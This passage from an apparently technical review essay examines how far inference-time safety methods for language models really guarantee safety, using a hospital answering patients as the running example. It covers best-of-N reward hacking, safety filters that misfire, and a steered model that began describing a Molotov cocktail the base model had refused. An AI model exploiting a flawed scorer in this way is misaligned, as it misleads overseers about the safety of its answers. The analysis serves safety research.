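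These tests can't rule out a decline at larger N. A fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000 affects at most 0.3% of the answers that best-of-32 returns, but up to 63% of those that best-of-10,000 returns.

### Choosing N from true rewards

A hospital with some clinician-marked answers can use them to find where the decline starts. Khalaf and colleagues call this *hedging*. Their HedgeTune algorithm takes answers with both scores and true rewards, and looks for the N at which further selection stops raising the average true reward. If the average changes direction several times as N grows, as in the four-group example, the N it finds may not be the best one.

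HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule. *Soft best-of-N* draws N answers and serves one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 this is the same as sampling from the base model, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. Another option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and serves the highest-scoring one. For evenly spread scores, it comes very close to the highest expected score possible at a given KL divergence from the base model.

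In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of answers. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Tuning λ found the peak when quality rose and then fell, but the best setting was λ = 0 when the small model was misleading throughout.

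Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using one half of the data and tested it on the other half. On the six bad combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32, and soft best-of-N did about equally well. Their measure of quality among the top-scoring answers predicted where a limit would help, but so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, and they could not distinguish the two predictors with these data.

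An estimated peak can still be wrong, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to overestimate it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, therefore choose N > 1 only if the data support an improvement. Their method needs one recorded answer with a true reward for each prompt, and it draws more answers from the base model to rank the recorded one. If the recorded answer beats a share u of them, best-of-N would return it about N · uᴺ⁻¹ times as often as the base model does. At N = 10, this ratio is 9.1 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.02 for a median one.

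Schweisthal and colleagues use these weights to estimate from the records how much each N would improve on the base model. They then compute lower confidence bounds on these improvements that hold for all candidate values of N at once. They choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. As the number of records grows, the probability of choosing an N that is worse than the base model falls to at most the chosen δ. In tests on GSM8K with a strong base model and the weak OASST scorer, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimate.

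The guarantee is only approximate for any given number of records, and large values of N need many. With 1,000 records and N = 256, weighting alone is about as precise as averaging eight answers drawn from best-of-256. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by adding predicted rewards and using the records to correct them. On GSM8K at N = 256, weighting alone gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as theirs. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts like those in the records.

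## Can steering the next word guarantee a safer answer than the base model's?

Steering can guarantee a safer answer if the exact probability that the base model will finish the answer safely is available after every word. Real systems have to estimate that probability, and there is no proof that steering with an estimate won't make answers less safe. Unlike best-of-N, which scores finished answers, steering has to score unfinished text because it acts while the answer could still turn out safe or unsafe.

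That score is the *value function*. For a prompt and the text so far, it gives the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model writes the rest. Suppose a patient asks about a missed dose, and the next word of the answer could be one of three:

| Next word | Base model's probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "skip" | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| "take" | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| "double" | 0.1 | 0.05 |

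The value of the text so far is the average of these values, weighted by the base model's probabilities, or 0.871.

### Filtering out risky words

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function as a filter. Before choosing each token, the method removes every candidate whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With c = 0.1, the filter removes "double". The probabilities of "skip" and "take" rise to 0.78 and 0.22, and the average value rises to 0.962.

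Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model on every prompt. The proof works backwards from the end of the answer:

1. A finished answer is either safe or not, whichever model wrote it.
2. Suppose the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model from the next token onwards.
3. If the text so far has a value of at least c, every token that the filter removes is worse than average, so the average of the rest can't be lower. If the prompt itself starts below c, every remaining token is above the old average, so the average rises.
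4. The filtered model is therefore at least as safe from the current token onwards too. Repeating the argument leads back to the first token.

Exact values would guarantee much more than this. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a filter with any threshold c above zero blocks the last token of every unsafe answer. After the first token, the filter also never runs out of allowed tokens. A partial answer's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, so if it is at least c, at least one of theirs is too. The filtered model would therefore never give an unsafe answer, unless no first token passed the filter.

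Assuming that the hospital can judge finished answers perfectly is a strong assumption. If it could, it could draw whole answers from the base model and serve the first safe one. The filter would still have practical advantages, since it can show the patient each word as it is written and doesn't discard whole drafts.

### How often the filter disturbs a safe answer

Some safe answers look dangerous halfway through. An answer that begins by describing an overdose may go on to explain how to avoid one. If its value falls below c along the way, the filter changes it unnecessarily and may make it less useful.

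With exact values, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p),

where p is the probability that the base model's answer is safe. For c = 0.1 and p = 0.95, this is 0.111 × 0.0526, or about 0.6%.

The proof uses the ratio of how likely the text so far is among unsafe answers to how likely it is among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and among safe answers it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, with no tendency to rise. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the money ever reaches k times its starting amount at 1/k. The odds that the answer is unsafe start at 1 to 19. A value of 0.1 means the odds that it is unsafe are 9 to 1, which is 171 times as high, so at most one safe answer in 171 ever reaches that value.

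The same formula holds across many prompts if p is the base model's overall safety rate, but the disturbances may fall mostly on a few prompts. On a prompt where the base model is safe only half the time, the bound is 11%.

A higher threshold disturbs more safe answers. At c = 0.5, the bound for p = 0.95 is 5.3%. Developers need higher thresholds only because their estimates are wrong. With exact values, a low threshold would already block every unsafe answer.

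### What estimated values do to the guarantee

Suppose the hospital's estimator gives "skip" a value of 0.05 and "double" a value of 0.5. The filter then removes "skip", and the true value of the answer falls from 0.871 to 0.617, which makes the filtered model less safe than the base model. Step 3 of the proof fails because the removed token was better than average. The increases in the remaining tokens' probabilities also multiply over a text, so there is no useful limit on how many times more likely the filter can make a harm that the estimator misses.

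In one of the real examples Einbinder and colleagues give, a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail. The base model declined and suggested legal hobbies, while the filtered model started to describe the device.

To limit needless changes despite such errors, they choose the threshold with conformal risk control, which sets a cutoff from past records. They collect safe answers from the base model and note the lowest estimated value each one reaches. With 1,000 such answers and a target of 5%, they pick the highest threshold that would have disturbed at most 49 of them. If new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, the filter will then disturb at most 5% of new safe answers on average, however poor the estimator is.

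This calibration doesn't restore the safety theorem, but it implies a weaker guarantee. The filter never lowers the probability of an answer it leaves alone. If it leaves 95% of safe answers alone, the filtered model must give safe answers at least 95% as often as the base model. This guarantee has the same form as the conservative constraint, with α = 0.05 and safety as the reward. But if the base model is safe 95% of the time, the filtered model is guaranteed to be safe only 90.25% of the time, so the rate of unsafe answers could still almost double, from 5% to 9.75%.

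### What the filter did in tests

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on small open models. Their estimator, a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input, ranked safe text above unsafe text well, but its probabilities were off by 0.13 to 0.20 on average, more than a threshold of 0.1. The table shows results for two public prompt sets, with a standard error of two to three percentage points on the safe shares.

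| Target for disturbed safe answers | HH-RLHF: safe | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | – | 86% | – |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 86.5% | 85% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 64% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44% | 90% | 48% |
| 65% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% | 31% |

At the 5% target, where the guarantee is strong enough to be useful, safety did not measurably improve. It clearly improved only at targets of 45% and above, where the guarantee is very weak. For HH-RLHF at 45%, the guarantee implies a minimum of only 0.55 × 84%, or about 46% safe answers.

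At the 5% target on HH-RLHF, the filter seems to have achieved so little because it mostly replaced one unsafe answer with another. It changed about 17% of all answers, and at most about 4 percentage points of that can have been safe answers. At least about 13 points must therefore have come from the 16% of answers that were unsafe, yet the safe share didn't rise.

Controlled decoding, an older kind of steering, multiplies every token's probability by the exponential of a constant times its estimated value, so every error in the estimates has some effect. An error affects the filter only when it moves a token across the threshold. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates, their filter gave more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings, and more than the base model in all 15. But random noise partly averages out over an answer, and the test doesn't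 cover an estimator that consistently misses one kind of dangerous advice.

All these results also depend on an AI judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled the estimator's training data and then scored the filtered answers. It agreed with human labels in 256 of 280 cases (91.4%). The gain at the 45% target on HH-RLHF was 9.5 points, about as large as the judge's 8.6% rate of disagreement with human labels.

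### A fixed allowance of harm for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for an absolute limit instead of an improvement on the base model. In their method, InferenceGuard, a cost model assigns a harm cost to the text as it grows, and each answer has a fixed allowance for its total cost. The system keeps track of how much allowance is left and treats this number as part of the situation when it chooses how to continue. (Ji and colleagues call this the safety state.)

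An answer that uses up its allowance gets an infinite penalty, so a policy with any chance of giving such an answer has an infinite average penalty. A policy with a finite average penalty therefore stays within the allowance with probability 1 ("almost surely"). This is stricter than limiting the average amount used, which allows an occasional answer to go far over the allowance.

The theorem has two conditions. Some policy must be able to keep every answer within the allowance, as a model could by refusing if refusals used none of it. The system must also find the best policy, which would mean searching every possible text.

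InferenceGuard searches only a small part of them. It writes 32 tokens at a time, drawing 128 continuations from the base model and keeping the best quarter. A critic network predicts whether each partial answer will finish with some allowance left, and the search rejects those predicted to fail. If it rejects every continuation, it tries once more with different tokens. If it rejects all of those too, it continues generating the answer anyway.

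On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, this raised the share of answers within the allowance from 29.47% to 91.04%. On Beaver-7B-v3, which has safety training, it rose from 75.89% to 100%. So about 9% of Alpaca's answers broke a limit that, under the theorem, the best policy never breaks. A policy that always refuses would probably have met the limit, so the search is the likely cause. The 100% on Beaver is only a test result, so it doesn't prove that the search always succeeds.

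The search did find answers that selection alone missed. Best-of-500 with the same allowance reached only 65.74% on Alpaca, which suggests that for about a third of the prompts, none of the 500 answers was within the limit. But InferenceGuard increased the average time per answer from 1.1 to 71 seconds on Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 seconds on Beaver.

"Safe" here means only that the total cost, according to the cost model, is no more than 10. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and grade the results. If the cost model gives a calmly worded but dangerous dose a cost of zero, that answer is safe under both the theorem and the test. A low cost also doesn't make an answer useful. A rival method that they steered with the cost model reached 98.4% on Beaver, but its average helpfulness score was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the base model, and the published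 examples are barely coherent.

Ji and colleagues also assume that costs are never negative, so an answer can't regain allowance it has used. But the average costs they report for InferenceGuard are negative on both models. With negative costs, harmless text early in an answer can add to the allowance and permit harmful text later, much as good answers offset bad ones under a constraint on the running total.

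### Putting a price on harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a penalty instead of an allowance. Their method, LARA, gives each answer the score

reward − price × cost,

where one model supplies the reward for helpfulness and another the cost. Developers often set such a price by hand. LARA calculates the lowest price that keeps the expected cost at or below a risk limit τ.

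With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given weight on harm again multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of the score. Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and reweighted them this way to estimate the average harm at a given weight. Raising the weight never raises that average, so a binary search can find the right weight.

They then applied the price to best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B. Lower costs are safer, and can be negative.

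| Risk limit τ | Price | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | not achievable | – |

The average cost met every achievable limit. The price jumps at −4.50, which is a useful warning that the base model has few safer answers left.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated weight on cost approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. Their error bound is far too loose to certify a weight calculated from 20 answers per prompt. Even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 and the other constants are all 1, one term in the bound is about 345, although the error in average cost can't exceed 2. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

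The link between the penalty weight and expected harm is exact only for a policy that reweights whole answers. Best-of-N also works on whole answers but only approximates that policy, so its average harm can differ somewhat from the calculated value. For a method that chooses one token at a time, the right probability of the next token depends on the scores of every possible way to finish the answer. No system can add up all these scores, so token-level methods score the partial text instead.

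A token-level policy can choose very differently from a whole-answer policy. Suppose two next words are equally likely under the base model. The first always leads to an answer with a score of 0.5, and the second leads to a score of 1 or 0 with equal probability. A token-level method that uses the average score leaves the two words equally likely. A whole-answer policy that multiplies probabilities by exp(10 · score) picks the second word about 74 times as often as the first, because it can then favour the good ending. A penalty weight that meets the limit under one policy may therefore not meet it under the other, which is why Chittepu and colleagues call their weight a heuristic for token-level methods.

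In tests with 1,024 prompts, best-of-20 with the calculated penalty for harm had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harm among the methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe RLHF, which trains the weights under a similar constraint, did better. The token-level methods reduced harm but were less helpful than the model they steered.

Those scores came from reward and cost models published by the same group as the training data. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing the penalty for harm made almost no difference to the best-of-20 results. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the reduction in harm still lacks support from an independent judge.

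### Improvement, limit or trade-off

The methods promise different things, and each promise depends on a learned model being right.

| Method | Promise | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding | At least as safe as the base model on every prompt | Exact values |
| InferenceGuard | Every answer within a fixed total cost | A correct cost model and a perfect search |
| LARA, whole answers | Average cost within a risk limit | A correct cost model, an accurate price and similar prompts |
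| LARA, token by token | A calculated trade-off, with no guarantee | – |

An improvement on the base model may not be enough. If the base model is safe on 30% of prompts, a filtered model that is safe on 31% satisfies the theorem. An absolute limit, by contrast, can allow a good system to get worse. If the hospital's baseline gives a harmful answer in 1 of 1,000 responses and the risk limit is 1%, a steered model can give harmful answers ten times as often and still meet the limit.

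A hospital that wants to do no worse than its baseline could set τ to the baseline's measured cost. But LARA limits only the average cost over all prompts, so gains for some patients could still offset losses for others. Value-filtered decoding prevents this only when its values are exact, and its calibrated version also controls only an average over prompts.

Measuring the risk after steering still depends on a learned model. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model to check each claim as the language model writes it, and rewrites the claims the guardrail flags. It then calculates an upper bound on the remaining risk that holds with high probability, but it defines risk by the guardrail's own score. If the guardrail rates a dangerous dose as safe, the system leaves the dose in the answer and doesn't count it as risk.

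## Can records of a safe policy show how far a new one may depart from it?

A hospital with labelled records of its baseline's answers can work out how far a new policy may depart from the baseline before expected harm passes a chosen limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this and proves that expected harm stays at or near the limit. The records let the hospital check whether the answers that become more likely are the harmful ones. Without them, a ratio cap of β guarantees only that expected harm is at most β times the baseline's.

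### Re-using old answers

Suppose clinicians have labelled 1,000 of the baseline's answers as harmful (1) or harmless (0). Four of the 100 answers that name a dose were harmful, as were nine of the other 900, so the baseline's harm rate is 1.3%. A new policy names a dose in 30% of its answers instead of 10% and is otherwise the same. Its likelihood ratio is 3 for answers that name a dose and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for the rest.

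*Importance weighting* multiplies the harm in each record by the answer's likelihood ratio before taking the average:

(4 × 3 + 9 × 0.78) / 1,000 ≈ 0.019.

The new policy's estimated harm rate is 1.9%, and it has not yet answered any patients. The ratio bound alone would allow a rate of up to 3.9%.

The method works because an answer y makes up a share π₀(y) of the baseline's records on average, and multiplying by π(y)/π₀(y) turns that share into π(y). Schweisthal and colleagues use the same idea to choose N for best-of-N. The method gives no information about answers that the baseline never gives, and its estimates are noisy for rare ones. If the new policy is 50 times as likely as the baseline to give a certain answer, one record of that answer counts as 50, and its label can move the estimate by five percentage points.

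### Why the best-looking candidate is worse than it looks

The hospital will usually have several candidates. Suppose there are 20, all with a true harm rate of 6%, and the limit is 5%. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard error of one percentage point, so each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to meet it is 97%. The lowest of the 20 estimates averages about 4.1%, so a hospital that picks that candidate will underestimate its harm rate by about two percentage points on average.

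Decision theorists call this the "optimizer's curse". In practice the candidates share the same records, so their errors are related, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The bias also affects a hospital that picks the boldest candidate that seems to meet the limit, because an unsafe candidate can seem to meet it by chance.

The hospital could set aside fresh records to check the candidate it has chosen, but this leaves fewer for choosing. It could also use bounds that hold for all candidates at once, as Schweisthal and colleagues do, but these are wider. Prinster and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control, and their proof covers the choice itself.

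### Adding one imaginary record

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to set a dial on a system using n labelled records. The dial could be the level of confidence below which the system withholds a claim. Turning it up must never increase the harm in any record. The rule picks the lowest setting at which

(total harm in the n records + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ,

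where B is the greatest possible harm and τ the risk limit. The extra B stands for the next patient, for whom the hospital assumes the worst because it can't yet know the outcome. Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold of their safety filter this way.

With 99 records, harm between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.05, the total harm may be at most 5. The imaginary record counts as 1, which leaves room for four fully harmful records. With fewer than 19 records, no setting passes, even if none shows harm. If τ is 0.001, at least 999 records are needed.

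The proof assumes that the records and the next case come from the same source, in no particular order. The next patient is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Someone who knew all n + 1 outcomes could choose the least cautious setting that keeps average harm at or below τ, and the next patient's expected harm would also be at most τ. The hospital assumes the worst about the next patient, so it always chooses a setting at least as cautious. Since more caution never increases harm, the next patient's expected harm under the hospital's setting is also at most τ.

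The last step fails if a more cautious setting can do more harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected harm can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the limit. They suggest replacing each record's harm at a given setting with its worst harm at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is very conservative unless more caution almost always reduces harm.

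### Clipping the new policy

An answer that names a dangerous dose does the same harm however the hospital sets a dial. Prinster and colleagues therefore attach the dial to the policy, so that it changes how often the system gives each answer. Their *clipped policy* gives each answer a probability proportional to

min(π(y), β · π₀(y)).

Suppose answers to a prompt fall into three groups that do harm 1%, 4% and 40% of the time. The table shows the probability of each group as β increases.

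| Answer | Harm rate | Baseline | β = 1 | β = 4 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dose | 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Usual dose | 4% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Unusual dose | 40% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Expected harm | – | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 9.5% |

The new policy breaks a 5% limit, but clipping at β = 4 brings it within the limit and keeps most of the increase in answers that name the usual dose.

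After clipping, the probabilities add up to less than 1, so they need rescaling. This raises the cap slightly, from β to β/ψ, where ψ is the sum before rescaling. At β = 4, ψ is 0.85, and the unusual dose ends up 4.7 times as likely as under the baseline. The rescaled policy matches the baseline only when β is no higher than the smallest likelihood ratio, which is 0.5 in this example, so setting β = 1 does not reproduce the baseline.

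Expected harm can also fall as β rises, so the proof for an ordinary dial doesn't apply. If the unusual doses were harmless, expected harm would rise from 1.3% under the baseline to 2.2% at β = 4, then fall to 1.9% under the new policy.

### Searching from cautious to bold

An ordinary dial allows a search that starts at the boldest setting and stops at the first one that passes. Prinster and colleagues search in the opposite direction. They start with a β low enough to reproduce the baseline and do the following for each value in turn:

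1. For each record, they divide the answer's probability under the clipped policy by its probability under the policy that gave it. This is the record's weight.
2. They estimate the largest weight that the next answer could have, and assume that this answer does the greatest possible harm.
3. They calculate the weighted average harm of the records and the imaginary answer together.
4. If the average is at most τ, they move on to the next β. Otherwise they stop and keep the last β that passed.

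If even the lowest β fails, the system serves the baseline.

Unequal weights make the check much stricter. If the weights of the 99 records average 1 but the next answer may weigh 5, the total weight is 104, and 5% of it is 5.2. The imaginary answer uses 5 of this, which leaves only 0.2 of weighted harm for the records, compared with 4 under equal weights. One harmful record is then acceptable only if its weight is at most 0.2, that is, if the clipped policy gives that answer at most a fifth as often as the baseline does. If the next answer could weigh more than about 5.2, the check fails even if none of the records are harmful.

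When the weights average 1, the largest weight that passes is

n · (τ − r) / (1 − τ),

where r is the weighted harm rate in the records. If all the records come from the baseline, the next answer can weigh at most β/ψ, so the formula links the cap to the number of records. With ψ near 1 and no recorded harm, a cap of 64 requires about 1,200 records at τ = 0.05 and about 64,000 at τ = 0.001. A hospital that wants a strict limit and a bold new policy needs a lot of labelled answers.

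This procedure can approve new behaviour from the first patient, because the baseline's records replace the budget that Conservative UCB has to build up before its first trial. The same new policy can also be used under different limits without retraining, because only β changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

Stopping at the first failure ensures that every β smaller than the chosen one also passes. By assuming the worst about the next patient, the hospital never chooses a larger β than it would if it knew that patient's outcome. This is still not enough for a guarantee, because the chosen β can depend on which case is missing from the records.

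Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three cases, two of them recorded and one the next patient. The table gives the harm in each case, where the maximum is 1 and the limit is 2/3. A fourth setting, the safest, harms no one.

| | Bold | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With the imaginary record included, the rule allows a total harm of 1 across the two recorded cases. If A is the next patient, the harms to B and C add up to 1 at every setting shown, so the rule picks the bold setting, which does A the maximum harm. If B is next, the bold setting exceeds the allowed total, so the rule picks the middle setting, which is the worst for B. If C is next, it picks the cautious setting, which is the worst for C. The expected harm is 1, which is 1.5 times the limit.

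The theorem therefore includes a term for *stability*, which measures how much the choice of β depends on any one case:

expected harm ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the records replaces another. The relative change is the difference between the two values of β divided by the smaller one. If one swap in 20 halves or doubles β and the others leave it unchanged, ε is 0.05. With a risk limit τ of 0.05 and B = 1, the bound is then 0.0975, almost twice the limit. The risk limit holds exactly only if no swap changes β.

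The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β, which clipping ensures. If β rises by 10%, min(π(y), β · π₀(y)) rises by at most 10% for every answer, and so does the sum ψ. No answer's probability can therefore change by more than 10% in either direction. Prinster and colleagues prove a similar theorem for dials that change the harm in each case directly, which they call *generalised conformal risk control*. Its bound is τ + K · ε, where ε is now the average absolute change in the setting. K, which the hospital can't choose and may not know, is the fastest rate at which any case's harm can change with the dial.

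If K is known, the hospital can allow for instability by using a stricter limit. It replaces the harm in each record with the lowest and the highest possible value and measures how far the chosen setting moves. It then lowers the limit until the sum of the limit and the resulting extra term is at most τ. According to Prinster and colleagues, a similar adjustment works for clipped policies.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, also bases guarantees on stability. He shows that the original proof first uses the assumption that harm never rises with caution to establish that the choice of setting is stable, then uses stability to limit the risk. The second step works whatever makes the choice stable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) avoids the stability assumption by adding a margin that covers every setting on a grid at once. For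 m settings and n records, the margin is of order √(ln m / n). Ignoring constants, this is 2.3 percentage points for 200 settings and 10,000 records, which is too large for a hospital with a limit of 1%.

### Serving the clipped policy

Calculating ψ exactly would mean adding up probabilities over every possible answer. To serve patients, the hospital can use *rejection sampling* instead. It draws an answer from the new policy and accepts it with probability

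min(1, β · π₀(y) / π(y)).

If the method rejects an answer, it draws another. In the dose example with β = 4, it accepts every answer that names no dose or the usual one, and 4 in 19 of those that name an unusual dose. Overall, it accepts 85% of draws, so ψ is 0.85.

When β is small, most draws from the new policy are rejected. Drawing from the baseline instead, and accepting with probability min(1, π(y) / (β · π₀(y))), takes fewer draws. At β = 0.5, every draw from the baseline is accepted, compared with only half of those from the new policy. At intermediate values of β, both methods can be slow, and Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing from a mixture of the two policies. They also describe a method that compares each draw with the previous one instead of with a fixed cap. That method approaches the clipped policy only after many draws, so stopping early can change the mix of answers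 that patients receive.

### A test on medical answers

The experiment closest to the hospital's problem used generalised conformal risk control to remove doubtful claims from medical answers, not to change a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from MedLFQA, a collection of about 4,900 consumer and clinical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer.

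The adjustable setting is a confidence threshold below which the system drops a claim, and the harm is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. Suppose an answer has one false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7. The false share is 1/3 with all three claims, 1/2 after the threshold removes the 0.7 claim, 1 after it also removes the 0.8 claim, and 0 only after it removes the false claim too, which leaves the answer empty.

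Prinster and colleagues tested limits from 0.5% to 10%. The false share, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, was at or below each limit. Their method also kept at least as many true claims as both Learn Then Test and the worst-case replacement from Angelopoulos and colleagues, and often many more. Learn Then Test needs a larger margin because it gives a high-probability guarantee.

This is good evidence that the method works on realistic data, but the theorem explains little of the result. The share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold removes a claim, so K is infinite or, on a grid of thresholds, very large, which makes the bound τ + K · ε useless. The labels also came from the model that wrote the answers, so the test counts an error as harm only if that model labelled it as one.

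### Tests of policy control

The second experiment did test clipped policies, on the problem of choosing which data to learn from. A model learned from a table of records to predict a number, such as the noise an aircraft wing makes or how much medical care a person uses. At each step it selected one record to learn from, favouring those with the least certain predictions. The researchers marked some records as forbidden, mostly unusual ones, which this method also tends to select. The baseline selected mostly typical records.

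The learner started with 48 records and took ten steps, with a limit of 20% on forbidden choices. Only about ten of those records were used for calibration. If their weights average 1 and none is forbidden, the next choice can weigh at most 2.5, so the learner had little freedom at first. Policy control still kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target on all three datasets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

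The third experiment used Pythia, a language model with only 14 million parameters, to propose sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. A sequence scores well if it contains certain patterns, but is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The researchers trained the baseline on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, which had produced about 50,000 scored sequences. They then trained the model for ten rounds on pairs of better and worse sequences, and clipped each new policy before using it.

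Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to over 80%. Policy control kept it near the chosen limit while the scores improved. With limits above 60%, the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

A limit above 60% makes sense when an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial, but not when it harms a patient. The experiment shows that clipping can work for sequences of symbols whose probabilities come from a language model. It doesn't show that a policy can improve much under a limit of 1% or less, where the formula for the largest weight allows a far smaller departure from the safe policy.

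In another test, Prinster and colleagues added policy control to a standard optimiser that searches a two-dimensional space and learns to avoid a forbidden region. They set a 40% limit on violations. The optimiser alone exceeded the limit at all three settings of its randomness, while the controlled version stayed below it and scored as well or better. Without policy control, the optimiser would have needed tuning by trial and error to meet the limit, and those trials would themselves have exceeded it.

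### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem's limit, like LARA's, covers only the average over prompts, so harm to dialysis patients could be much higher. The hospital could run a separate search on dialysis records, but it would need enough of them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of records a hospital might collect. Suppose many hospitals each use 99 records to set an ordinary, finely adjustable dial with a 5% limit on yes-or-no harm. Their harm rates will average 5%, but about 44% of the hospitals will exceed 5% and about 9% will exceed 8%.

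Seldonian algorithms, proposed in 2019, address this with a high-probability guarantee. They return a policy only if there is enough evidence that it meets the limit, so the probability of returning one that doesn't is at most δ. Prinster and colleagues point out that clipping can make someone else's unsafe policy safe, which these algorithms can't do.

Importance weighting corrects for the change in policy, but not for a change in patients. If a new drug brings in questions that are rare in the records, the limit may no longer hold. The new policy can also cause such a change itself, for example by asking a follow-up question that leads to a prompt the baseline rarely saw. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring the prompts and recalibrating when they change.

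Computing the weights also requires the probability of each recorded answer under both policies. A language model assigns a probability to any text it could write, but a company that offers a model only through an interface may not reveal that probability. For best-of-N and other methods that select among finished answers, the hospital would have to estimate these probabilities, and the proof doesn't cover errors in the estimates.

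The experiments approximated the weights even with exact probabilities. After several rounds of updates, the exact weights depend on every order in which the past cases could have occurred, and 20 cases can occur in more than two billion billion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and take the largest weight in a sample as the largest possible. The theorem applies to exact weights, so the good results with approximate weights are only empirical. Their pseudocode also estimates a single ψ for each β. A hospital that has to answer every patient needs a separate ψ for each prompt, because the new policy may depart further from the baseline on some prompts than on others.

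### When the limit leaves no room

The theorem assumes that the baseline already meets τ. A loose limit makes this easy, but it can also allow more harm than the baseline causes. In the dose example, clipping at β = 4 meets the 5% limit with about two and a half times the baseline's harm. Setting τ to the baseline's harm rate would prevent this, but it would leave the search almost no room to depart from the baseline.

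Suppose 10 of 10,000 baseline answers did harm and the hospital sets τ = 0.001. At the lowest β, the clipped policy is the baseline and every weight is 1. The imaginary record, which has the greatest possible harm, raises the average to 11/10,001, just above the limit. The check fails, so the search stops before trying higher values of β and the system serves the baseline, even if the new policy would do no harm. More records don't help if the recorded harm rate stays at the limit, because the imaginary record always raises the average.

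A limit of τ = 0.0011 lets the baseline pass, but the policy can hardly change, because the next answer can have a weight of only about 1 unless the estimated harm falls. Raising τ to 0.002 allows a weight of about 10 if the estimated harm stays at 0.1%, but the hospital has then agreed to let harm double. It may even have agreed to let harm more than double, since 10 cases in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

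To show that a new policy is no more harmful than the baseline, the hospital would need to test the difference in harm between the two policies instead of testing the new policy against a fixed limit. For each record, the difference is (likelihood ratio − 1) × harm. In the example with 1,000 records, the average difference is an increase of 0.6 percentage points, so the new policy would fail. The baseline always passes this test because its ratios are all 1. Any other policy passes only if its estimated reduction in harm is larger than the uncertainty in the estimate, and that is hard to achieve when the baseline's records contain only ten harmful answers.

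## Can a system learn from users' preferences while staying above its baseline?

A system can learn from users' comparisons of answers while staying above a baseline if the constraint uses a measure of quality that the system can infer from those comparisons. The known guarantee covers only the better of two answers shown side by side, and it relies on a model of how people choose.

### Why comparisons don't fit the budget test

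Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, because ratings are noisy and people use the same scale differently. The standard model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives each answer a utility f and assumes that

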